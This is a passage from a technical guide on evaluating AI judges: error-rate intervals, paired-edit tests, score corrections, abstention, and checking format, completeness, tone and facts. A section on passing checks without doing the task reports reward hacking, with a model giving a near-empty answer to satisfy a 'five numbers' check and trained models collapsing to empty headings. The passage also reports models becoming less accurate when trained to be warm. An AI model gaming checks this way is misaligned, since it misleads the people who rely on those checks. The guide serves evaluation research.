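0.8 ± 1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 50) = 0.8 ± 0.11

or roughly 69% to 91%. The judge may be giving false credit to almost a third of failures or to fewer than a tenth. Fifty failures are enough to show that it does much better than a judge that accepts everything, but they can't separate a judge at 80% from one at 85%. Cutting the interval's width in half takes 200 failures.

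This formula (the Wald interval) works badly with small samples and with rates near 0% or 100%. If the judge caught all 50 failures, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages offer, gives 93% to 100%. For 40 out of 50, it gives 67% to 89%, close to the Wald interval. For four out of five, it gives 38% to 96%, so a test with only five failures barely narrows down the true negative rate.

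The interval also matters when a team is deciding whether to call a criterion unverifiable. In the example with 1,000 outputs, *J* is 0.04, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.08, so the judge is of little use on this criterion. A small test might give the same 0.04 with an interval that reaches 0.5, and the team couldn't yet tell whether the judge is useful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates and *J*, each with an interval. It also advises against assuming that rates measured on one policy hold for another.

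### Testing with pairs of edits

A planted error is most informative when paired with a harmless edit. The tester makes a small change to an output so that it no longer meets the criterion, then checks whether the judge's verdict changes. A second edit, such as a formatting change, doesn't affect the criterion, so the verdict should stay the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of breaking edits that change the verdict *sensitivity*, and the share of harmless edits that leave it unchanged *invariance*.

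A judge's verdict should change when an edit affects whether an answer meets the criterion (sensitivity) and stay the same when it doesn't (invariance). A judge that always accepts has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity but no invariance. Most tests for bias in judges measure only invariance. They check whether the verdict changes when someone lengthens an answer or swaps the order of two answers, so a judge can pass all of them without reading the criterion.

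Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to go further than their evidence and tested whether judges noticed. Some edits made a claim cover more cases, such as a wider population or "all" instead of "some". Others made it stronger by deleting a "may", adding an intensifier or dropping the conditions under which the effect appeared. In the council's report, which says "subsidies may have reduced peak demand in the pilot homes", an edit could change "the pilot homes" to "homes across the city" or "may have reduced" to "clearly reduced".

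Three people read all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original and decided whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. For 246 of the 288 edits meant to break the criterion, at least two of the three annotators judged that the edit did so. The 190 harmless edits were harder to get right, because the model that wrote them had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. The annotators could not agree on the two types of harmless edit that changed a sentence's length, so the researchers dropped both types and kept 96 of the 190.

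Seven judges then graded each sentence. The researchers set the cutoffs so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90, which makes their sensitivities comparable. Invariance averaged 0.945, but sensitivity averaged 0.319, meaning the judges changed their verdict after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least at 0.093.

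The judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases (0.383) than when it made the claim sound more certain (0.262). All seven showed this difference, though for Llama 4 Scout it was tiny. They noticed a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time but a deleted hedge only 21.0%. The results for the two kinds of edit overlap, since the judges noticed a dropped condition more often than two of the edits that widened a claim. In a rubric, "does not overstate its findings" should probably be two criteria, one about the cases covered and one about the certainty expressed.

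Paired edits are quick to label because the annotator only has to look at the change. They work only if the original meets the criterion. If a report already contains a false claim, adding a second one does not change the correct verdict on "no false claims". Chen and colleagues worked with single sentences and their evidence, so their results don't show how well a judge finds the same edit in a 20-page report.

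### Gold labels that a judge can match without reading

Even good agreement with gold labels can mislead if the failing outputs look different from the others. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to pick which of two answers the labels preferred, based on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. They looked at five public collections often used to test judges. On the four that contain such pairs, the predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

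The highest figure was for human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers. RewardBench, another of the four, was built so that the preferred answer would not simply be the longer one. But this overcorrected, and always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

The same thing can easily happen in a team's own test. If the good outputs come from the current policy and the bad ones from an older model that writes less, a judge can separate them by length. In one collection whose labels depended on how the text was produced, surface features predicted 99.6% of the labels. It is worth checking how well length alone predicts the gold labels before crediting the judge with predicting them.

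### Correcting the judge's scores

Once a team knows both error rates, it can correct a policy's average score. With a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, a judge will overrate any policy that meets the criterion less than 75% of the time and underrate any policy above that, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out. If the judge accepts a share *y* of the outputs, the share that really meets the criterion is

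*x* = (*y* − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the judge in the example, it gives (0.986 − 0.95) / 0.04 = 0.90, the correct value. If the judge had rejected two of the 100 failing outputs instead of five, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected score would be 0.60. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the measured rates, so the correction is least reliable for judges with a small *J*, whose scores need the most correction.

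*Prediction-powered inference* avoids dividing by *J*. It takes the judge's average score on a large set of unlabeled outputs and adds the average difference between gold label and verdict on a small labeled set. If the judge accepts 78% of the unlabeled outputs, and the gold acceptance rate on the labeled set is 12 points higher than the judge's, the estimate is 90%. A refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they predict the labels poorly, so a bad judge can't make the estimate worse than one based on the gold labels alone.

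How many gold labels does this save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that the answer depends on the squared correlation between verdict and truth, written ρ². The verdicts can remove only the part of the uncertainty that they predict. Even with unlimited free verdicts, *n* gold labels do the work of at most *n* / (1 − ρ²), and no other unbiased method can do better. In terms of the quantities above,

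ρ² = *J*² · *x*(1 − *x*) / (*y*(1 − *y*))

Their main result is about weak judges. Suppose the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the policy meets the criterion. Then ρ² is at most one half, so the verdicts at most double the worth of the gold labels. Dorner and colleagues prove this with calculus, but there is also a shorter argument:

1. Imagine guessing from the verdict whether an output meets the criterion. Always guessing "yes" is wrong 1 − *x* of the time. Following the verdict is wrong at least that often, because the judge's agreement is no higher than *x*. Always guessing "no" or doing the opposite of the verdict is no better. So the best guess is wrong at least 1 − *x* of the time.
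2. Take all the outputs with the same verdict, and let *m* be the share that the best guess gets wrong. The variance of the truth within this group is *m*(1 − *m*). Since *m* is at most one half, this is at least *m*/2.
3. Averaged over accepted and rejected outputs, *m* is at least 1 − *x*. The variance left after seeing the verdicts is therefore at least (1 − *x*)/2.
4. Without the verdicts, the variance was *x*(1 − *x*). The share left over is at least 1/(2*x*), which is never less than one half.

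The gold labels are thus worth at most 2*x* times as much, or 1.8 times for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time. Most judges do not get near this limit. If both of the judge's rates are 85% and the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the judge accepts 78% of the outputs, and

ρ² = 0.7² · 0.09 / (0.78 · 0.22) ≈ 0.26

so 100 gold labels do the work of about 135. The table compares this case with three others.

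| Policy's success rate | TPR | TNR | Agreement | ρ² | 100 gold labels do the work of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.26 | 135 |
| 90% | 99% | 5% | 89.6% | 0.01 | 101 |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.49 | 196 |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.90 | 973 |

The second row shows the silent judge from the earlier example, which has higher agreement than the judge in the first row but is almost useless. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of agreement short of 100%. For example, if 99% of outputs meet a criterion and a judge accepts a random 99% of them, its agreement is 98% and its average score is exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which outputs meet the criterion.

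The last row is the exception to the limit. A judge can be right more often than the policy if judging is much easier than the policy's task, for example when the judge has an answer key or only needs to find a named fact. The gold labels can then be worth far more than double their number. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction *e* of the policy's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/*e*. Preparing a criterion well can therefore save much more labeling than a statistical correction.

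In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, the gain was often well below double. It clearly exceeded double only when strong models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat but did not change the overall result.

A method that accepts a small bias can sometimes do a little better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the policy's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labeled outputs. When the method also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best alternative's, with the largest gains when there were few gold labels. *Beyond Consensus* also used a small labeled set to model each judge's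 errors, which cut its largest estimation error to 1.2%, about half that of the best voting method.

All of these corrections apply to averages. A team can use them to find that a policy meets the criterion 90% of the time, but not to find which outputs fail it. They are therefore useful for comparing policies but much less useful for choosing the best of several answers.

### What a team can do without gold labels

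If there is a correct answer to whether an output meets a criterion, then when two judges disagree, one of them must be wrong. Sonnet and Flash disagreed on 21.5% of their ResearcherBench verdicts, so at least one of the two was wrong at least 10.7% of the time. This lower bound is easy to calculate and can be enough to show that there is a problem.

Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence, because judges share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that Jev, an inexpensive classifier, made most confidently. When three language-model judges marked the same items, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about half would have. Copies of one model are no better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between their errors for Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging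 nine votes reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.05 independent ones.

DeShong and colleagues suggest running checks on candidate judges to narrow the choice before involving experts. They tried this on five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The checks looked for missing or constant scores, compared cheap local judges with commercial ones, and tested whether judges favored models from their own family. They revealed that some of the coach's answers had been cut off and that one judge was reporting hallucinations that no other judge reported. But DeShong and colleagues say the process can't establish whether a judge is accurate, and no expert has yet graded the answers.

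Another weakness is that their rule keeps a local judge unless the data show that it differs from the commercial ones, so a smaller test will tend to let more judges through.

Planting errors in a report is usually the best way to test a judge when experts are scarce. Anyone can change "1,200 homes" to "120 homes" and see whether the judge still accepts the report. A judge that misses most of these changes is not ready for use, but one that catches them may still miss subtler mistakes.

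### Do judges say when they cannot tell?

Silent failure would matter less if judges flagged when they could not check something. Many prompts allow this, but judges often don't do it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had four models check claims against evidence and allowed the answers "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the models chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time. On 35 claims without enough evidence, they did so 9% to 29% of the time.

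These rates came from a prompt that described conflicting evidence in detail and gave three examples. When the prompt only named the four options, the models took a side on 59% to 64% of the claims labeled as having conflicting evidence. The labels come from an existing dataset, and no one has independently confirmed that the evidence on all these claims really conflicts.

When Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in a separate question whether the evidence pointed both ways, they answered yes for about two thirds of the claims with conflicting evidence on which they had given a one-sided verdict. A team may therefore learn more by asking "is there evidence against this?" as a separate question than by adding a "cannot tell" option. This is only a partial fix, though. Requiring the models to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict improved three of the four, but many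 of the errors remained.

Voting can hide one judge's doubts. In a panel of three models, almost half of the wrongly one-sided verdicts (13 of 27) came from two judges outvoting a third that had not taken a side. Labeling a claim as conflicting whenever any judge did cut the rate of wrongly one-sided verdicts from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on claims with clear evidence from 78% to 67%.

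Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule about when not to pick a winner. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges the exact results for two answers on five criteria. If the results conflicted, with each answer better on at least one criterion, the judge had to say that the rubric did not determine a winner. Six models without step-by-step reasoning broke this rule in 9% to 81% of cases, though they made no mistakes when there was no conflict. Models with reasoning broke it only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when the judges had to read the answers themselves, even reasoning models often picked a winner where four human raters had agreed that there was a conflict. GPT-6.1-sol did so in 16 of 45 cases.

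A larger model isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test that includes unanswerable questions, found that larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models tended to answer wrongly when they lacked information, while small models sometimes declined to answer even when they had enough.

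Declining too often is also a problem. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when models were re-asked questions they had answered with "unknown", this time without that option, they were right about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked why they had declined, they nearly always said that the question was unanswerable. So neither a judge's "cannot tell" nor its explanation proves that the evidence is missing.

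Another approach is to ignore low-confidence verdicts. This did not work well for Xu's panel, whose average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it was right to do so. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set the confidence threshold. An uncertain judge first searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. The method guarantees, at a chosen statistical confidence level, that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit.

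That guarantee covers all errors together, which is not enough when most outputs are good. The silent judge in the example accepts 95% of the failures but is wrong on only 10.4% of all outputs, so it would meet an 11% limit without ever declining to answer. A team that cares about false credit needs a separate limit for errors on failing outputs, and enough failing outputs to set it.

The measurement also has to count the cases where the judge declines to decide. If the judge declines hard cases and the team leaves them out, both error rates look better than they would on the full set. Policies that produce more hard cases may also gain an advantage, because the judge skips more of their outputs. The simplest solution is to report, alongside the two error rates, how often the judge says "cannot tell" on outputs that meet the criterion and, separately, on outputs that fail it.

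## Format, completeness and tone

Format is often easier to verify than completeness or tone, although a judge can seem to need only the output to assess all three. Programs can check many format requirements exactly. Judging completeness requires knowing what the report should have contained, and whether the tone is suitable depends on whose opinion counts.

### Format and explicit instructions

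IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, established the practice of using programs to check whether models follow instructions. Its roughly 540 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, including ones about length, capital letters and lists (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026). *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a harder successor with 58 types. It acknowledges that many instructions people give in practice can't be checked easily, and that some of the benchmark's own instructions may seem contrived.

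Newer benchmarks combine programs with a judge. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an outline for a document and attaches instructions to individual sections. In one task, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. A program can check both requirements against that section alone. The section must also discuss what the championships mean to the global hockey community, and a model judge, Gemma-4-31b, decides whether it does. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. The final score combines the program's exact verdicts with the judge's much less certain ones.

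"Has a summary for each section" also needs both a program and a judge. The program can find the sections and the text labeled "Summary", but the judge must decide whether that text summarizes the section. The criterion combines several verdicts, one for each section. Suppose a report has eight sections with good summaries, and the judge recognizes each good summary 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will accept all eight only 66% of the time. If one summary is missing, the judge may see the other seven and accept the report, which is the partial satisfaction error that Peng and colleagues found. It is safer to have a program split the report and give the judge one section and its summary at a time.

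Model judges make a fair number of mistakes when they have to assess format. The four judges that Pan and colleagues tested were right 66.8% to 86.1% of the time on format and structure. These cases were harder than average because at least one judge had disagreed with the others on each. That may be why format looked much easier on RuVerBench. Pan and colleagues also consider instructions with conditions or sequences, such as "if the data are incomplete, add a warning", the hardest to judge, but their own figures are mixed. On the hard cases, gpt-oss-120b's balanced accuracy fell from 80.0% for ordinary lists of constraints to 61.8% for these instructions, while GPT-4o's rose from 48.5% to 68.0%.

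The choice of judge can affect scores more than the differences a team hopes to measure. When three judges marked one model's answers against whole checklists without explaining their verdicts, GPT-5.1 gave a score of 55% and GPT-4o gave 80%. When the judges marked one criterion at a time and wrote an explanation before each verdict, all three gave scores between 62% and 74%.

### Passing the check without doing the task

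Even a program that checks one criterion perfectly checks only that criterion. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well until they added an instruction to include exactly five numbers. The model then answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check. Three strong model judges gave the original answer an average of 9.33 out of 10 for quality and the new one 2.00.

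Training on such checks can make this worse. In five training set-ups with small models, Yoon and colleagues raised the share of instructions satisfied on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The quality scores come from a model judge, so they are less certain than the program's results, but a judge doesn't have to be very good to notice that an answer is nearly empty. Goldstein and colleagues found that after 180 training steps on IFTrain, a set of program-checked instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had reached the maximum reward, but its median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some outputs were just empty headings.

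The same model did not collapse this way when the reward also included criteria about content. The training tasks differed in other ways too, but a version with more similar instructions gave the same result. *VerIF* (2025), which trained a model on both program checks and a judge's verdicts, also supports combining them. Removing the judge lowered the score on CFBench, a broader test of instruction following, from 72% to 59%. Removing the program checks left that score almost unchanged but lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 81.7% or 76.2%, depending on the version.

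A program can check word counts and headings, but a rubric also needs at least one criterion that a nearly empty answer would fail.

### Noticing what is missing

A judge can fairly easily check whether the council's report on home batteries "mentions that households volunteered for the pilot". The criterion "omits nothing important" is harder to apply, because the judge has to know that volunteers may differ from other households, realize that the report should say so, and notice that it doesn't.

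*AbsenceBench* tests only the last of these steps. Models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model got above 40.0% on code changes. Finding added lines was far easier for the three models tested on it, which scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes.

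The researchers suspect that models miss gaps because of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other parts of a text, since a gap gives it nothing to attend to. Consistent with this, placing a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. But a judge's user can't add markers without already knowing where the gaps are. Letting models reason first raised scores by only 7.9%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A standard file-comparison program would find every missing line, so the test mainly shows a weakness. In real work, the judge usually has no complete copy to compare with.

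The medical notes that Fox and colleagues used are closer to real work, because the judge had to compare a note with the transcript of a conversation. Removing a fact completely from a note was surprisingly hard. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the researchers' checks. Repetition also makes omissions harder for the judge to detect. The best of the eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the correct one at a rate of 0.69 when no trace of the fact remained, but only 0.53, barely above guessing, when the note still stated it elsewhere. By the same logic, a judge may not notice that the council's findings section lacks a key figure if the summary mentions it.

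Asking the judge to look for omissions mostly made it stricter. A judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the transcript supported the note flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of perfect ones. When the prompt also asked whether anything important was missing, those rates rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. The gap between these last two rates is small and was not clearly different from zero once Fox and colleagues counted each note only once.

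*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports the same problem in judges of medical chatbots. On HealthBench, where clinicians considered 77% of the answers incomplete, adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.3-70B's F1 for finding incomplete answers from 0.07 to 0.61. The score rose mainly because the judge called more answers incomplete. Across judges and prompts, the AUC, which is the chance that a judge ranks a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, stayed between 0.49 and 0.66. Guessing would give 0.5.

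### Turning omissions into things to look for

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning the question about absence into many questions about presence. Their method works as follows:

1. A model lists the medically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another step removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how important each remaining fact is.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note.
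4. A fixed rule decides from these verdicts whether to flag the note.

The separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of perfect ones, giving a Youden's *J* of about 0.22. A single long prompt that told a model to make and check the list itself, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, giving a *J* of about 0.31. It also cost about a tenth as much per note. Both methods still missed most omissions. The best of the original designs that gave scores had a *J* of only 0.02.

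The quality of the list matters a great deal. A cruder method listed about 62 facts for each consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the perfect notes, because no sensible note contains every detail of a conversation. Reference answers can also be a poor source for the list. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by clinicians and found at least one important discrepancy with the transcript in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

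The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The method resembles the way the researchers built the test, and they run judges of this kind commercially. A physician who reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which method had produced which verdict sided with the new method every time, but that physician is a co-author. The eight original designs also gave the judges no room to reason. A different family of judge models did better on single notes with one of the original prompts, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and less than 4% of perfect ones. But these judges also found omissions much harder to detect than added or altered statements.

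Human review doesn't automatically solve the problem. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, though they did equally badly on other errors.

For the council's report, an expert's list of required points might include the volunteers, the cost per home and the weather during the pilot. The score measures how much of that list the report covers, so it won't detect the omission of an important point that the expert forgot.

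### Whose opinion makes a verdict on tone correct?

If the council wants residents to find its report clear and respectful, the gold labels should come from residents, and a weaker judge only needs to predict their reactions. If it wants the report to meet a professional editor's standards, residents' ratings are the wrong labels, no matter how many it collects.

Experts and ordinary readers can disagree even about which of two texts is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated people to compare short literary passages by trained writers and AI models, without telling them who wrote which. When the models had only instructions and examples, the results imply that the trained readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the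 time and the general readers about 57%. When a model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

The trained readers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. For passages from models without fine-tuning, kappa on writing quality was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Experts in other studies agreed even more closely. *RAVEL* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.71 for pairs of writing experts scoring AI-written texts.

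Low agreement between individual readers does not make their average reaction unmeasurable. If *r* is the reliability of one reader's rating, the reliability of the average of *k* readers is

*R* = *k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays, found that one reader's score for organization had a reliability of 0.62. Averaging three readers' scores raised it to 0.83, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Agreement on natural phrasing and creativity remained low even with three readers. By the same formula, if one reader's reliability is 0.08, it takes about 46 readers to reach 0.8. A team that wants to calibrate a judge to ordinary readers should therefore plan to collect many ratings of each text.

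### Experts, lay readers and model judges on the same texts

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared all three kinds of judge on replies written by GPT-5.6 Luna to people who had described their problems on Reddit. The judges looked for three groups of behaviors: *soothing* (comforting the person), *reframing* (offering another way to see the situation) and *endorsing* (agreeing with the person's account of what had happened and who was to blame). The experts were two people from a professional counseling program, and the lay readers were 94 US adults. The table shows their agreement, where 1 is perfect.

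| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual lay readers | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expert average and Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Expert average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Expert average and lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay average and Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
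| Lay average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On these replies, the model judges were a better substitute for experts than lay readers were. A majority vote of lay readers missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts marked, even though the form included a direct question about it. The models' agreement on endorsement (0.75) is harder to interpret, because the experts agreed at only 0.40. The models may be applying the definition more consistently, or they may share a tendency that the experts don't. Sixty replies and two experts are too few to tell which. The models' higher agreement with the expert average also doesn't show that they judge better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's noise.

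Sometimes the model and the experts apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate news summaries that experts had also rated. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Both models' agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, which sounds like the easiest criterion, it was −0.42 and −0.11. Crowdworkers also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39.

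The rubric's wording may partly explain the negative agreement. Under the rubric, a fluent summary has no formatting problems, but all the summaries were in lowercase. When Haldar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the judges' internal activity, agreement rose to between 0.56 and 0.60, so that activity evidently contained useful information about fluency that the judges' scores did not convey. A team that sees negative agreement should check whether the judges and experts interpret the criterion the same way before looking for a better judge.

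### When tone and length affect other verdicts

A model judge might also accept polished prose because it resembles what the judge itself would write. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues) tested this idea with *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For text-quality criteria, low perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, while the scores models gave when asked correlated at 0.44. Detailed rubrics improved the correlation across all criteria by at most 4%. The study used models of the GPT-4 generation. It shows that familiarity predicts human ratings, but doesn't prove that judges rely on familiarity.

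But a preference for familiar prose would bias comparisons between human and model writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge favored AI-written stories in a way that human judges did not, although none of the stories carried an author's name.

Tone can also hide a problem from people. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed users' accounts more often when told to reply as a friend than as a therapist. Lay readers rated the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Both were more soothing than the model's default replies, so a comforting tone may have made the difference in content harder to notice.

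The size of length bias is especially hard to determine because length is sometimes real evidence of quality. A longer report has more room for the required facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that error rates were 0.32 percentage points lower for each additional 100 characters in a model's answer. A judge that prefers longer answers may therefore be partly right. Comparing acceptance rates for long and short answers will overstate the bias, but gold labels biased toward length can hide it.

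A cleaner test is to pad an output without adding information and see whether the verdicts on other criteria change. For the council's report, a tester could take copies in which a citation doesn't support its claim and add wordy transitions to some of them. If the judge rejects the padded copies less often than the unpadded ones, length is affecting its verdicts on citations. Someone should first check that the padding adds no new claims.

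### Warmer but less accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly studied the effects of training models to be warmer. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the AI's replies to be more empathetic without changing the content, and trained five models on the results, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using the much older GPT-2 to calculate whether a text was more likely to follow "The friend said" or "The stranger said". Even a very weak model could therefore track how warm the outputs became.

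The researchers tested accuracy on questions with known answers. The warmer models made more errors on every test:

| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 points, and the original rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match this average. Errors rose by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

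Warmth itself seems to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two models in the same way on cold, direct replies, and both did about as well as before or better. The warm models' answers were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a team relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

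A rubric can turn this kind of damage into an apparent improvement. If *w* is a criterion's weight and Δ*x* is the real change in the share of outputs that meet it, which *J* shrinks in the judge's scores, the measured change in the total is

Δscore = Σ *w* · *J* · Δ*x*

Suppose warmth has a weight of 0.2 and accuracy 0.8. Training makes 10 points more of the outputs warm enough and 7.4 points fewer of them accurate. With perfect judging, the score falls by 3.9 points:

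0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 7.4 = −3.9

If the judge's *J* is 0.9 for warmth but only 0.2 for accuracy, the score rises by 0.6 points:

0.2 · 0.9 · 10 − 0.8 · 0.2 · 7.4 = +0.6

Reporting the two criteria separately would help, but the drop in accuracy would still show up as only 1.5 points, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

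## Factual accuracy

To apply the criterion "The report is accurate", a judge has to find the claims in the report, find evidence about each one, decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and decide whether the evidence is correct. A weaker judge with a search engine can usually pick out the claims and compare one claim with one passage. It is much less reliable at finding evidence for technical claims, and it can easily accept a false source that looks credible.

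### Splitting a report into claims

Most systems check a long text one claim at a time. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. It splits a text into short statements, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google instead of a fixed source, searching repeatedly for each statement and judging it from the snippets in the results.

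Newer systems built for research reports read whole documents. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, describe a checker called DeepFact-Eval that handles each sentence as follows:

1. It reads the full report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes several search queries and summarizes the documents they return.
3. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
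4. If the evidence is still too thin and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can introduce errors. No one can check "it fell by 12%" without knowing what fell, and a true claim may become false if it loses a qualifier such as "in the pilot homes". *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, therefore keeps an extracted claim only if it can be understood on its own, is specific enough to verify, makes a single assertion and preserves the original meaning. Small errors also add up, because a sentence passes only if the judge accepts every statement in it.

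A report can contain a hundred trivial truths and a false conclusion and still have a high share of supported claims. Huang and colleagues rated each claim's importance on a five-point scale, from irrelevant to essential, and sampled the important ones more heavily.

### Finding the evidence

When a search finds nothing, the claim may be false or the search may have failed, and checkers handle this uncertainty very differently. Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 sentences from research reports. All but one of the comparisons below used GPT-4.1 or a stronger model. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported sentences. It relies on snippets, and the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a document. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent reused as a checker, rejected only 1% of the supported sentences but accepted about 78% of the unsupported ones, often because it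 had found a source on the same topic. Its overall accuracy was much higher than SAFE's (69.1% against 55.9%), but both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 accepted 92% of the supported sentences and caught about 80% of the unsupported ones. With Qwen-3-32B, a fairly small open model, those figures fell to 77% and about 66%. Its balanced accuracy was still higher than SAFE's with GPT-4.1, so a better procedure can more than make up for a weaker judge. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFact-Eval, because experts settled the final labels after reading its arguments.

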